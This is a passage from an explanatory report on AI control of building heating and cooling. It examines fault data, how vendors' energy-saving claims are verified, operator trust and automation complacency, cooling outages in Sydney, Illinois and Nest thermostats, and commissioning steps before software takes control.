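Such faults are common in Swiss heat pumps. *HEAPO* (2025) combines meter data from 1,408 households in the canton of Zurich with reports from energy consultants who visited some of them. The published counts imply about 410 reports. In 41% of them, the heating curve, which sets the water temperature for each outdoor temperature, was too high. In 36%, somebody had mistakenly switched on a reduced night temperature, and in 26% the heat pump kept heating when it was already warm enough outside. If households asked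 for a visit because their bills were high, these problems may be less common in other households.

A visit is more useful than a warning alone because the consultant can correct all three settings on the spot. But the finding doesn't prove that a visit is necessary, since software that compares a house with similar houses might detect unusually high consumption, and a connected heat pump could transmit its settings. With *HEAPO*, researchers can test how many of the consultants' findings the meter data would have revealed. Some problems would probably still need a visit, such as poor pipe insulation, which appeared in 9% of the reports, or badly arranged air ducts.

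### Missing failures and incomplete repair logs

Developers of predictive maintenance need many examples of equipment running until it fails, but well-run buildings produce few because technicians replace worn parts early and each kind of failure is rare. Several types of fault occurred only once in the data Roelofs and colleagues used. Artificial fault data can't yet make up for the shortage. Roelofs and colleagues cite an attempt to generate it for substations, but the results were not reliable enough to train a detector.

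This shortage helps explain why much of what developers call predictive maintenance is early detection. The autoencoder detects that operation has already changed, and the Aalborg ranking estimates when the change happened. Neither of these district heating methods forecasts the date of a failure. Four days' notice can keep a customer from losing heat, but it is too short for planning next year's replacements.

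Service records could supply more examples if they described the faults better. They usually give the date the customer called, but the fault may have begun weeks earlier. Suppose a valve starts leaking on 1 March and the customer calls on 20 March. If a developer labels only the last week before the call as faulty, the model learns to treat 12 days of leakage as normal operation. Labelling all of February and March as faulty would instead teach it to treat a month of normal operation as a fault.

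The cause may be missing too. Some reports contained too little information for Roelofs and colleagues to label, and they treat the labels they did assign as expert estimates. Researchers who compared two years of FDD data from 12 campus buildings with manually entered work orders also had trouble using the orders to confirm faults. Faults that waste energy without making anyone uncomfortable rarely appear in the log.

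Technicians could fix much of this by recording which part was faulty, what the measurements were and when the repair ended. It is just as important to record visits where they find no fault. Without those records, nobody can calculate how many warnings were false, and the developer has no reliable way to reduce that number.

### Faults that periodic inspection misses

Periodic inspection can leave a fault undetected for years. Crowe and colleagues cite a recommendation to recommission existing buildings every three to five years. If visits are four years apart, a hidden fault that can start at any time will last two years on average before anyone looks for it. Monitoring software that runs every day can report it within hours or days.

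Timing can also hide a fault from a competent inspector. An outdoor-air damper stuck closed looks right on a hot July day, when it should be closed, so an inspector who only compares its position with the control sequence will find nothing wrong. FDD software would miss the fault in July too, but it would still be collecting data in October, when the damper should open. The inspector could have found the fault in July by commanding the damper to move, so the software's advantage depends on how thorough the inspection is.

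Savings figures are also weak evidence for continuous monitoring. Crowe and colleagues cite a median whole-building saving of 9% for FDD and 6% for recommissioning. The evidence is weak because the figures come from different buildings, and organisations that buy FDD often improve their energy management in other ways at the same time. Both savings depend on somebody repairing the faults, and the prevalence data suggest that many warnings go unanswered for months. Supply-air humidity faults, for instance, were present on 43% of days in the units that had them. The data don't show whether operators ignored the warnings, judged them false or lacked the time and money to act.

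Software can also make some of the repairs. Crowe and colleagues expect automatic correction to deal with some miscalibrated temperature sensors and with valves that keep opening and closing, and cite field tests of the method. This would leave technicians more time for stuck dampers, worn belts and failed pumps, which need tools and spare parts.

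## Savings reported by companies, and how they are verified

*Low-Cost Energy Meter Calibration Method for Measurement and Verification* (2016) points out that energy savings cannot be measured directly, so the figures that companies report, like those from field trials, depend on a baseline. How far an owner can trust a company's figures depends on who calculated the baseline and what else changed in the building.

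### A baseline from earlier meter data

The main guides to measurement and verification are ASHRAE's Guideline 14 and the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP). Under the protocol's Option C, the analyst uses the meter for the whole building, often with a year of data from before the change and a year from after it. Gondian and Thiery (2026), in *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings*, describe a common baseline model called the energy signature:

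daily use = base load + heating slope × degrees below the heating threshold + cooling slope × degrees above the cooling threshold

An office might use 1,500 kWh on a mild day, plus 120 kWh for every degree the average outdoor temperature falls below 15°C. On a 5°C day, the baseline is 1,500 + 10 × 120, or 2,700 kWh. If the meter reads 2,400 kWh under the new controls, the saving is 300 kWh. The analyst adds up these daily differences over the year.

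Option B covers only the equipment that the project affects. Changes elsewhere in the building then matter less, but the equipment needs its own meter.

Earni (2021), in *Coping with the Unexpected*, distinguishes routine from non-routine adjustments. The baseline model automatically makes routine adjustments for conditions that change all the time, such as outdoor temperature, production and the time of the week. Non-routine adjustments account for events outside the project that the model does not include, such as a tenant moving out.

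### An empty floor

Suppose the baseline model predicts 1,000 MWh for the first year of AI control and the meter records 850. The apparent saving is 15%. But one floor stood empty all year, which would have cut consumption by 60 MWh under the old controls too. The corrected baseline is 940 MWh, so the saving is 90 MWh, or 9.6%.

The 60 MWh is an estimate. The saving would be 11.5% if the right figure were 40 MWh, and 7.6% if it were 80 MWh. The correction should include the energy used by the lights and computers that the tenant took away, but not the whole drop in energy use on that floor. If the old timetable would have kept heating the empty rooms and the AI turned the heating down, that part of the drop counts as a saving from the AI. Whoever makes the correction therefore has to know how the old controls handled an empty floor.

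Software can detect some events from meter data. In a worked example from the Bonneville Power Administration, an American federal electricity supplier, a building uses 17% less energy than its model predicts during the daytime and evening for two working weeks in May. The drop is easy to see on a chart, but it counts as a non-routine event only if it is not part of normal operations, which someone has to find out.

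If the tenant in the 15% example left in the week the AI started, the meter would show a single drop, and no analysis of that meter's data alone could divide it between the two causes. The facility operator knows the moving date, and the energy manager may be able to read a separate meter for the floor. Software with access to floor meters and lease records could also find the move, but somebody has to anticipate that kind of event and connect the software to those sources.

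It also matters who looks for changes in the building. A company that earns a share of the savings has good reason to report a new server room, which raises consumption and hides part of its saving. It has less reason to look for an empty floor, which lowers consumption and makes its saving appear larger.

### How accurate automated verification is

Gondian and Thiery tested baseline models on 3,000 simulated French homes with six years of weather data. They fitted each model to one year and used it to predict each of the other five, which gave 90,000 comparisons per method.

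| Baseline model | Average error in annual energy use |
|---|---|
| No weather correction | 5.9% |
| Outdoor temperature, same thresholds for every home | 1.9% |
| Outdoor temperature, thresholds fitted to each home | 1.6% |
| The same, with sunshine added | 1.3% |

Without a weather correction, a reported saving of 5% is smaller than the typical error. A good model reduces that error enough to measure most of the savings that companies claim.

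One of the most reliable methods gave a 95% range of about 3.3% either side of the prediction, and the true consumption fell inside it 94% of the time. For the office with the empty floor, that range would put the saving between about 117 and 183 MWh. The real saving of 90 MWh is well outside it because the range accounts for ordinary variation but not for a tenant moving out.

Results from real buildings are worse. Gondian and Thiery cite a 2019 test by Touzani and colleagues, who used data from commercial buildings that had undergone no known retrofit. Even with the best method, the 95% ranges contained the true annual consumption only 71% of the time. The test could not show whether the statistics were at fault or some buildings had changed without anyone recording it. An owner should treat the software's stated range as too narrow until someone has checked for such changes.

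An earlier study of the same type found that the models tended to predict slightly more energy use than the buildings recorded, which would appear as a saving even where nobody had done anything to save energy. The researchers could not tell whether the models were biased or the buildings' energy use had fallen over time.

Methods for handling unusual events are less settled. Touzani, Ravache and colleagues, in *Statistical Change Detection of Building Energy Consumption*, call identifying and adjusting for them an outstanding challenge. In *Detecting the undetected*, Fernandes, Crowe and colleagues (2023) still list basic open questions: how to tell an event from acceptable noise, how often events happen and how large they are, and whether software can handle them automatically. Research continues, for instance in *A hybrid statistical-engineering approach to enhance the performance of non-routine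 event detection* (2026).

Noise limits how quickly software can detect a small change in consumption. In the simulated homes, even the better models were typically off by about 20% on a single day. If an empty floor cut a building's consumption by 6%, the drop would take about six weeks to stand out from errors of that size, assuming the errors on different days were independent. It might take less time in a large office, where consumption is probably steadier than in a house.

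People and software have shared the work of verifying savings. A fact sheet from the State of Connecticut describes a pilot in which Berkeley Lab loaded meter data from shops, offices and other businesses into its verification software every quarter. The analysis charts were checked to see whether savings were accumulating as expected. Most of the pilot's projects involved lighting, where savings are easier to verify than those from a controller whose behaviour changes with the weather and the number of people in the building.

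### Schneider Electric's 22%

Schneider Electric (2026), which sells building controls, announced in September that AI can cut a building's energy use by up to 22%. The company did the research itself on several types of building in Australia, India and the United States, using models that it had checked against pilot installations. The announcement does not report the pilots' measured savings or how closely the models matched them.

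The 22% saving is relative to traditional controls. Prim.hu's *Az MI lefaraghatja az épületek energiafogyasztásának ötödét* (2026) describes the 7.2–12.7% saving from AI as relative to smart building controls without AI. If the 22% and 12.7% figures belong to the same building, 100 MWh under traditional controls would fall to about 89 MWh with smart controls and 78 MWh with AI added. About half of the 22% saving would then come from the smart controls alone. For an owner who already has a modern building management system (BMS), the 7.2–12.7% range is the relevant one.

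Schneider's results from working buildings are more informative than the 22%, which comes from models. Schneider Electric's *Using AI to Optimize HVAC Systems in Buildings* reports that about five winter months of AI control in 624 school buildings cut heating energy by 4%, electricity by 15% and complaints by 23%. If heating made up 60% of the schools' energy use and electricity the rest, the combined saving would be 8.4%, which is within the range Schneider now gives for AI alone. The school results are still the company's own figures, and they don't cover the cooling season.

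### Two systems that respond to empty rooms

A pilot in California used a stronger check. The software, described in Volent and Vangilder's *Smarter Buildings, Smarter Savings*, adjusts air and temperature room by room according to who is there. The evaluators used Option B with readings every minute, alternated periods with the system on and off, and converted the results to a year of typical weather.

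In a university building of about 1,700 square metres, annual electricity use fell by 36%, from 108,124 to 68,859 kWh, although the paper reports 38%. In a small office it fell by 443 kWh, or about 9%. At 25 cents per kWh, the office would save about $110 a year, which is very little compared with the cost of sensors and airflow controls for nine zones. The pilot also resolved old complaints about uneven temperatures. Volent and Vangilder contrast these results with a vendor's claims of 15% less electricity and 35% less gas at another university building. They took those claims mainly from marketing material and describe them as not independently verified.

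The best-known hospital claim of 2026 is harder to assess. R-Zero (2026) announced a 30% reduction in HVAC energy at a children's hospital, describing a deployment across 521,000 square feet (about 48,000 square metres). R-Zero's own case study, *Stanford Medicine Children’s Health cuts HVAC energy use 30% with AI-Driven optimization* (2026), describes a narrower project, in which the system ran on four floors and the problem was over-ventilation of administrative areas on evenings and weekends. The hospital's engineer reports 30% savings "in some areas".

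The energy figure fits the narrower description. R-Zero reports a saving of 23,000 kWh, which at 30% implies a baseline of about 77,000 kWh. The Californian university building used more than that in a year, and the hospital is nearly 30 times as large as that building. R-Zero does not state the period, but if it was a full year, the 30% cannot refer to the HVAC energy of the whole hospital.

R-Zero measured the saving itself, and *As AI Stresses the Grid, R-Zero Looks to Reduce HVAC Use* (Russo, 2026) calls the work an internal study. The case study describes tracking BMS data and comparing them with the existing control sequences. The announcement describes an IPMVP comparison with a pre-project baseline, and the company says it verifies savings against utility bills. Neither document includes the baseline model, the weather adjustment or a list of other changes at the hospital.

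A bill for the whole site would be a poor check on a saving this small. Even if the hospital used no more electricity per square metre than the university building, 23,000 kWh would be about 0.7% of its annual use, which is below the average error of the best models in the French simulations. Meters on the affected air-handling units would be enough to verify the saving.

The saving is plausible because the system reduces the airflow when a room has been empty for 15 minutes and restores it when someone returns. Any building that ventilates empty offices at night will benefit from this. R-Zero also reports that the project won regional ASHRAE awards judged on measured performance. But R-Zero's fees depend on verified savings, so the hospital has good reason to have someone else check the calculation.

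### A Hamburg office and a pre-pandemic year

*Wie viel Energie KI im Gebäudemanagement spart*, an article from the German trade publisher Haufe, reports that the property investor CLS Holdings fitted AI radiator thermostats in its 1986 head office in Hamburg. Energy use fell by 18.6% in the first year and by nearly 25% in the second, both compared with a pre-pandemic year. The article does not identify who measured the energy use or mention any adjustment for weather or the number of people in the office.

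Working from home is the obvious change since the baseline year. It could raise or lower heating use, because empty rooms need less heat but also lose the warmth of people and computers. The thermostats adjust for days spent working at home, so some of the fall in heating use is due to them. Measuring how much would require estimating what the same half-empty rooms would have used with the old thermostats. The extra saving in the second year could come from better learning by the thermostats or from a milder winter.

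Haufe gives the same 18.6% for the Kaiser Hof in Cologne, a much newer building where AI took over the central building controls. The match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to ask both owners for their meter data. CLS was satisfied enough with the thermostats to extend them to 19 buildings.

The head of Aedifion, a German supplier, also says in the article that its technicians often find expensive mistakes while setting up the software, such as heating that runs all summer or heat pumps that start more than 40 times a day. Correcting these mistakes increases the saving, and in a before-and-after comparison the whole saving is attributed to the AI. Some of the corrections are retro-commissioning rather than AI control, though the software may have helped to find the faults.

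Short measuring periods also make reported savings less certain. Trane Technologies' *AI and Energy Management* reports a 42.7% reduction in HVAC energy use over four months at Meera Tower, a 52-storey residential building in Dubai. Cooling demand there differs greatly between winter and summer, so four months of data cannot establish an annual saving.

### One house over two winters

Samuel Gibbs, a journalist at The Guardian, tested AI heating control in his 1930s brick house. According to Journal du Net's *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle vraiment faire baisser votre facture de chauffage ?*, he controlled the heating manually in the first winter, running it for two hours each morning and evening and turning off the radiators in empty rooms. In the second winter, he used a system lent by its maker, Tado, with a connected thermostat on each of 13 radiators. Gas use over 213 days, excluding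 hot water, fell by 18%, from 14,316.7 to 11,735.7 kWh.

The house was also much warmer, which makes the result more impressive if the winters were alike, but a milder winter would also leave a house warmer on less gas. Neither Journal du Net nor a second account, Dnews' *Άφησε την AI να ελέγχει τη θέρμανσή του επί 2 χρόνια*, mentions a weather adjustment. If a house is on average 10°C warmer than the air outside, a winter that is 1°C milder cuts the heat it needs by about 10% at the same indoor temperature. Gibbs could check for this effect with daily gas readings and temperatures from a nearby weather station.

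The comparison is also fairer than many because Gibbs had been frugal before. Tado's own figure of a 22% saving is an average from its users, according to the footnotes to tado°'s *Smart Radiator Thermostat X*. Dnews puts Gibbs's saving at about £206 a year and the price of the system at about £930, plus a yearly subscription of about £30. If the whole saving is real, the equipment would pay for itself in a little over five years, counting the subscription but not installation costs.

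The system needed one correction. In the first week, Gibbs found that a radiator in an uninsulated porch was using too much energy, and he changed its setting. After that he left the system alone all winter. A thermostat can detect that a porch cools quickly, but it can't tell whether anyone sits there. If the radiator had kept giving off 500 watts for eight hours a day, it would have used about 850 kWh over the 213 days, a third of the reported saving.

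## Surveys, interviews and incident reports on people as checkers

Samuel Gibbs needed only a week to find the radiator in his porch that was wasting gas. Professional operators have a harder job because they may have to spot one bad setting among thousands of sensible ones, or restart a dozen chillers by hand before the water in the pipes gets too warm. A person can have information about a building that the software lacks and still do this job badly because of too little attention, practice or time.

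### What data-centre operators would leave to AI

The Uptime Institute, a company that inspects and rates data centres, surveys their owners and operators every year. In spring 2026 it asked for which tasks they would allow AI to make operational decisions, assuming adequate training on historical data. Respondents could choose several tasks. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, compare the 613 answers with 630 from the year before:

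| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Arranging staff and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Changing equipment configuration | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

Operators accept AI that reads data far more readily than AI that acts on equipment. Only 31% would let AI choose setpoints even within fixed ranges, which is roughly how Luo and colleagues' chiller controller worked. Trust fell for three tasks, rose for two and stayed the same for one in the figures from Donnellan and colleagues, although they write that it declined across most uses. With about 600 respondents a year, chance alone could move the setpoint figure by five points. The clearest change was in another question, where 40% named a lower risk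 of human error as a benefit of AI, down from 51% in 2025.

From 2022 to 2024, Uptime asked a yes-or-no question about trusting a trained AI with operational decisions in a data centre. FOSS Force (2024) reports that 76% answered yes in 2022, 64% in 2023 and 58% in 2024. Uptime's chief technology officer, Chris Brown, thought operators had learned that the technology was not ready.

In 2026, 91% of respondents would allow AI to do at least one task. This doesn't show that trust has recovered from 58%, because someone who would let AI only sort alarms could truthfully have answered no to the old question.

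Most of these answers are opinions about something the respondents have not tried. Donnellan and colleagues note that few organisations have used AI built for data centres, and they suggest that reports about consumer chatbots have shaped people's views. The question did not specify a type of AI, and the respondents included senior executives and IT managers as well as people who run cooling plant. Google's operators, who had worked with AI recommendations for some time, asked for more automation. The survey is better evidence of what owners will permit than of what AI can do safely. Office operators might answer differently, since a bad setpoint in an office usually leads to complaints rather than overheated servers.

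Operators in the same survey trusted their data much more than they trusted AI. On average, more than 90% were very or mostly confident in the quality of the readings from their sensors, software and equipment. Nobody compared those readings with a calibrated instrument. In the commercial buildings that Crowe and colleagues studied, software at some point reported a faulty room-temperature sensor on 46% of terminal units. Data centres may well maintain their sensors better, but an operator who is confident in a reading has little reason to check it.

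### Why operators change automatic settings

The campus energy office at the University of California, Davis, adjusts a building's temperature or carbon dioxide level in response to feedback from the people in it. *TLC Building Study*, a student project by Filani, Jubju and Borchert on a new teaching building, explains that the adjustment usually depends on how many people make the same or a related complaint. This prevents one person's preference from setting the temperature of a lecture hall, but someone alone in a small office with a stuck damper may wait a long time for help.

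The students had planned to check whether the rooms with complaints were too warm or stuffy, which would have shown how often complaints pointed to a real problem. They dropped the idea after consulting the energy office. They found that the building used about 14% more energy than its design model had predicted. The model assumed average weather and a different pattern of use, so it is unclear how much of the excess, if any, came from adjustments after complaints.

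The extra energy an override uses depends mostly on how long it lasts. Suppose an operator switches a 10 kW fan to manual for an evening event, and the fan then runs through the 12 hours each night when it would normally be off. It uses an extra 120 kWh on the first night. If nobody switches it back for 60 days, it uses an extra 7,200 kWh, and all but the first 120 kWh is wasted.

A BMS can prevent this by cancelling overrides after a set time. But some overrides protect the building from a fault. If an operator has set a damper's position by hand because its temperature sensor is wrong, automatic cancellation puts the damper back under the control of the faulty reading. If operators entered a reason with each override, the next shift could tell which ones protect against a fault.

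### Watching a system that rarely fails

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate a process because they regard people as unreliable, and then leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

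Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where hardly anything happens for much more than half an hour. A controller that acts every five minutes, like the one Luo and colleagues built, takes 288 actions a day. If one action a month is bad, the operator has to find it among more than 8,600. Each action is also hard to judge, because the software bases it on dozens of measurements at once. Bainbridge concluded that an operator in this position can only judge whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable overall.

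Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. It also requires a current picture of the plant, which operators build while controlling it and lack when they are called in by an alarm. Since automation tends to fail in unusual conditions, the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant still have skills from years of manual control, but their successors will not. She recommended regular periods of manual control or, failing that, practice on a simulator.

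Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) raises the same concern about data centres, describing the loss of skills as an often overlooked risk of AI tools. It also points out that AI could simplify some roles, which would help fill entry-level jobs faster. In the 2026 survey, 53% of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier. If both effects are real, AI could ease the shortage now but leave fewer people who can run the plant by hand in ten years. An operator could measure the loss of skill by timing staff on a practice restart before and after a year of automatic control.

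People may also over-rely on software, accepting its recommendations without checking them properly. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on this problem in "Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation" (2010). They found it in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice did not overcome it. People monitored automation worst when other tasks competed for their attention, as they normally do for a facility operator. Many of the experiments simulated flying or process control, so the size of the effect in buildings is uncertain.

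*Building trust* (Weinschenk, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers at two Sydney universities asked people to deal with a burst water pipe with the help of AI suggestions. Participants trusted the suggestions more when they had less to keep in mind. When the software also showed the odds of each decision going wrong, their trust did not fall as they had more to keep in mind.

Weinschenk, who works for the Uptime Institute, presents this as a way to make staff trust AI tools. But more trust helps only if the suggestions are right. The useful measure of a checker is how many wrong suggestions they reject and how many right ones they accept.

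Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and an operator rejects half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. If rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to a right setting, and rejecting a right one always leads to a wrong setting, the operator corrects 10 mistakes and introduces 4. This raises the number of right settings from 80 to 86. If a better version of the software gets 98 right, the same operator corrects one mistake and introduces about five, which lowers the number of right settings from 98 to about 94.

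This calculation weights all mistakes equally. The check is still worth having if the mistake the operator catches would have frozen a water coil and the five new ones each waste a few kilowatt-hours. This is a reason to ask for approval only for the few actions that could do serious damage and to let the software carry out the rest.

### Thirteen chillers in Sydney

Microsoft's cooling failure in Sydney shows how hard it can be to take over from automation. According to the company's review, quoted in Data Center Dynamics, lightning struck electrical infrastructure 18 miles from the site on 30 August 2023, and the voltage sagged at 6:41 p.m. local time. About 20 chillers in several data centres faulted. Some restarted automatically, as they should have, but 13 did not.

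Technicians went from building to building, restarting the chillers on the roofs one after another. By the time they reached the last five, the water in the chilled-water loop was so hot that it could have damaged the chillers, and a protective device kept them from starting. The five chillers served two neighbouring data halls. As the halls heated up, some equipment began shutting down automatically, and at 9:34 p.m. staff began switching off the rest remotely. The chillers were running again at 10:12 p.m., after the water had cooled, and the halls were back to normal temperatures by 11:30 p.m. Most services recovered by the next morning, but the last ones took until 4 September.

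Microsoft's preliminary review, quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*, concluded that the night team was too small to restart the chillers in time on such a large campus. The company temporarily raised the team from three technicians to seven. Its later review concluded that three would have been enough if they had first restarted the chillers where the heat load was highest. Other staff were also on site, but only those three could reset chillers.

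The later explanation is plausible. The two halls needed at least four of their seven chillers. According to the preliminary review, all five that had been running faulted, and one of the two on standby worked. If that one kept running, three early restarts would have been enough for these halls, and the team managed eight restarts elsewhere before reaching them. Putting these halls first would have delayed other buildings, but Microsoft judged that the site as a whole would have tolerated the delay.

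Michael Hughes, who ran Microsoft's data-centre operations in the region, argued that software should have restarted the chillers without manual intervention. Microsoft has since changed the chiller management system to do this. John Booth, a consultant, thought the design flaw lay earlier in the sequence, because the voltage sag should have triggered the backup generators. He recommended testing the whole site against such events, including chiller failure and recovery.

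The automation that failed in Sydney was ordinary restart logic, and Microsoft's review does not mention AI. Staff knew about the fault and acted on it, so inattention was not the problem. The incident supports what Bainbridge argued about people taking over from automation. Staff had to do an unusual job across a large site, under time pressure, with a procedure unsuited to a failure of that size. More technicians, a better restart order or working restart software could each have prevented the overheating, and the software would have needed the fewest people at night.

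### Undrained cooling towers in Illinois

In November 2025, a cooling failure stopped trading for more than ten hours at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. CME rents space in a data centre in Aurora, near Chicago, from CyrusOne. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports CyrusOne's explanation that staff and contractors did not follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. The cooling system became overloaded and temperatures rose. The building never lost power, and automation played no reported part in the failure.

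CME added that the first attempts at repair made the problem worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail. The two companies have opposite interests here, because tenants can sometimes end a lease over repeated cooling failures. But by CyrusOne's own account, people at its site made the original mistake.

Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) cites a confidential report on the causes. CyrusOne first told its clients about emerging problems at 4:19 a.m. Chicago time on 27 November, Thanksgiving Day. CME sent its message that trading had halted at 8:41 that evening, according to Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025). That was more than 16 hours after the first warning, which left time to recover. CME also had a backup site near New York, but decided not to switch to it because the information it had suggested the outage would be short.

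People made at least two consequential errors, one in draining the towers and one in the first repairs, and a third decision looks wrong in hindsight. CyrusOne responded with new cold-weather procedures, more engineers on site, more training and sturdier equipment. Most of these measures still rely on people. Another option would have been a sensor to confirm that the towers had drained, since software is good at checking routine steps.

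### Thermostats with flat batteries

Residents had to take over when Nest's smart thermostats failed in January 2016. A software update contained a bug that stayed hidden for about two weeks, according to one of the company's founders. Green Building Advisor quotes Nest's explanation that some thermostats stopped responding or did not charge their batteries properly, and then shut down. One owner of two thermostats woke up in a house at 60°F (16°C) and could not turn up the heating by hand. The owner called customer service four times and spent more than two hours on hold.

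Restarting a dead Nest thermostat could take nine steps. AppleInsider's *Software bug shuts down Nest thermostats, turns off heating for unlucky customers* describes taking the device off the wall and connecting it to another power source. eWeek's *Nest Issues Update to Fix Thermostat Glitches* reports that Nest said a "small percentage" of users were affected. Nest later told customers that 99.5% were back online. If a million thermostats were in use, the remaining 0.5% would be 5,000 homes without working heating controls in winter.

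This fault came from an update, not from the software's choice of temperature, but AI controllers also receive updates, and one bad version can reach every building on the same day. In Sydney, three technicians had 13 chillers to restart, and Nest's telephone staff faced the same shortage of people on a larger scale. A mechanical backup control on the thermostat would have let residents turn the heating on without calling anyone.

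### Failures without a count of successes

As far as the companies have reported, none of these three incidents involved an AI controller. In May 2026, a cooling failure at an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in northern Virginia cut power to some of its servers. CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* gives the company's description. The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia* noted at the time that Amazon had not explained why the cooling could not keep up. Without that explanation, the outage is not evidence for or against AI control.

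Public records often lack such details. ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло более чем* (2026) describes a register of fires, power failures and similar events at data centres, compiled from published reports. For 53 of the 93 incidents, the reports did not identify the equipment at fault. Such reports are unlikely to identify the kind of software controlling that equipment, so the absence of well-documented AI failures does not show that AI controllers rarely fail.

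The register is also a poor guide to trends, because much of the steep rise apparent in its early data came from missing records of older incidents. It first contained 47 incidents from 2024 or later and 46 from earlier years. When it grew to 174 incidents, only three of the additions were from 2024 or later, while the number of older incidents nearly tripled to 124.

Figures on human error have a different weakness. ITdaily's *Human Errors Remain Main Cause of Data Center Power Outages* reports an Uptime estimate that people play a direct or indirect part in 66–80% of serious incidents. Uptime Institute (2026) again found that the most common human failing is not following procedures, as happened in Aurora. In the 2026 survey, 89% of respondents who had experienced a damaging outage thought that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. They were judging in hindsight,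 and they blamed management and design as well as the technician on shift.

The 66–80% does not show that replacing people with software would prevent most outages, because the effect depends on how many faults the software would contain. Suppose the staff of a group of data centres deal with 500 equipment faults in a year. They contain 496, and their mistakes turn the other four into outages. A fifth outage happens before anyone can react. People contributed to 80% of the outages but handled more than 99% of the faults correctly. Replacing the staff would raise the number of outages from 5 to 11 if software could contain 490 of the 500 faults, and reduce it to 2 if software could contain 499.

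Surveys give a rough idea of how common failures are. In 2026, 47% of respondents said that their organisation had had an outage with some impact in the past three years, down from 74% in 2020, and 10% of those who had one described their worst outage as serious or severe. But outages that staff prevent, for example by restarting a chiller in time, don't make the news, and a technician who notices a wrong reading may correct it without writing anything down. Operators could fill this gap by logging every manual intervention, including those that prevented an outage and those that proved unnecessary.

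## How on-site validation is carried out and what the law requires

An operator can judge a controller's settings only if the readings on the screen are right and the equipment does what the screen shows. Engineers and technicians confirm both on site before the software takes control. The order of their checks matters because later ones rely on earlier ones. Suppose an owner wants AI software to choose the supply-air temperature and the share of outdoor air for an air-handling unit that supplies 4 cubic metres of air per second. The unit is similar to the seventh one in the Canadian building NE01, which serves six classrooms and an office area.

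### Matching readings to devices

The controls engineer starts with the unit's points, which are its individual readings and commands in the BMS. This unit might have about 20, including four air temperatures, the duct pressure, the fan speed and the positions of the dampers and valves. A technician goes to the unit and disturbs one sensor at a time while the engineer watches which value changes. To check a command, the engineer sends it and the technician reports which device moved.

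A correctly wired sensor can still give wrong readings. Many sensors send a voltage, which the BMS converts into a temperature. Suppose a sensor's 0–10 volts represents 0–50°C, but the installer entered 0–40°C in the BMS. Every reading is then 80% of the true value, so 10°C appears as 8°C and 25°C as 20°C. A technician who checked the sensor only on a cold day might add 2°C to every reading, which would still leave the reading 3°C too low when the true temperature is 25°C. Comparing the sensor with a calibrated thermometer at two well-separated temperatures reveals the wrong range.

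The mixed-air sensor needs the most care because outdoor air and return air can flow through the duct in layers. With outdoor air at 10°C and return air at 22°C, the mixture might be 13°C near the bottom of the duct and 21°C near the top. The technician therefore averages readings from several evenly spaced places. If the BMS sensor sits in a cold layer, recalibrating it won't help for long, because the layers shift when the dampers move. The usual remedy is an averaging sensor, a long element that crosses the whole duct.

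### Moving the equipment and repairing it

Once the sensors are reliable, the engineer commands the outdoor damper to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% open while the technician watches the blades. The BMS may read the position from the damper's motor, so if the linkage between motor and blades has slipped, it can show 100% while the damper is shut. Airflow is not proportional to blade position, so a damper 25% open may let in 40% outdoor air. The technician measures the airflow at the minimum position, and the engineer uses that figure to set the fresh-air limit.

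To test the valves, the engineer closes both, waits for the coils to settle and applies the NIST rule for closed valves. If the supply air is 2°C warmer than the rule allows, the likely cause is a leaking heating valve, because the technician has already checked both sensors. At this airflow, an extra 2°C is about 10 kW of unwanted heat.

The unit should also have a frost thermostat, which protects the water coils independently of the BMS. The technician cools its sensing element and confirms that the fan stops, the outdoor damper closes and the heating valve opens, even with the BMS disconnected. The technician has to do this test before any AI software moves the damper in winter.

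Repairs should be made before the software's training data is collected. A model trained while the valve leaks will treat the extra 10 kW as normal, and its predictions will be wrong after the repair. Early repairs also prevent the savings they produce from being credited to the AI later. An owner who can't afford every repair can leave some faulty equipment out of the software's control. For instance, if the damper sticks, the software could control only the supply-air temperature while the damper stays on its old rules.

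### From agreed limits to control

The facility operator and the controls engineer then agree what the software may do. In this unit, they might allow a supply-air temperature of 13–20°C, changing by no more than 1°C every 15 minutes, and require at least 1 cubic metre of outdoor air per second while people are in the building. They might also cap carbon dioxide at 1,000 parts per million in each classroom. The engineer programs the limits on commands into the unit's local controller, so they still apply if the AI software fails. To test them, the engineer sends a setpoint of 25°C. The controller should hold 20°C and raise an alarm.

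Next, the software runs in shadow mode, calculating commands without sending them. At one command every five minutes, it produces 4,032 in two weeks. The software can list those outside the limits and those more than 2°C from the conventional setpoint, so the engineer only needs to examine examples from each list. A proposed command to supply 20°C air on a hot afternoon, for example, may come from a faulty room sensor or a missing forecast.

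Advisory mode is the first test of how the software's settings affect the rooms. The software might recommend a start time and a supply-air temperature for the next morning. The operator accepts or rejects the recommendation, writes down the reason and later compares the predicted room temperature with the measured one. If the model predicted 21°C by 8:30 but the classrooms reached only 19.5°C, it overestimates the heating. If the operator rejects a recommendation because of an exam in room 3, the software needs the exam timetable.

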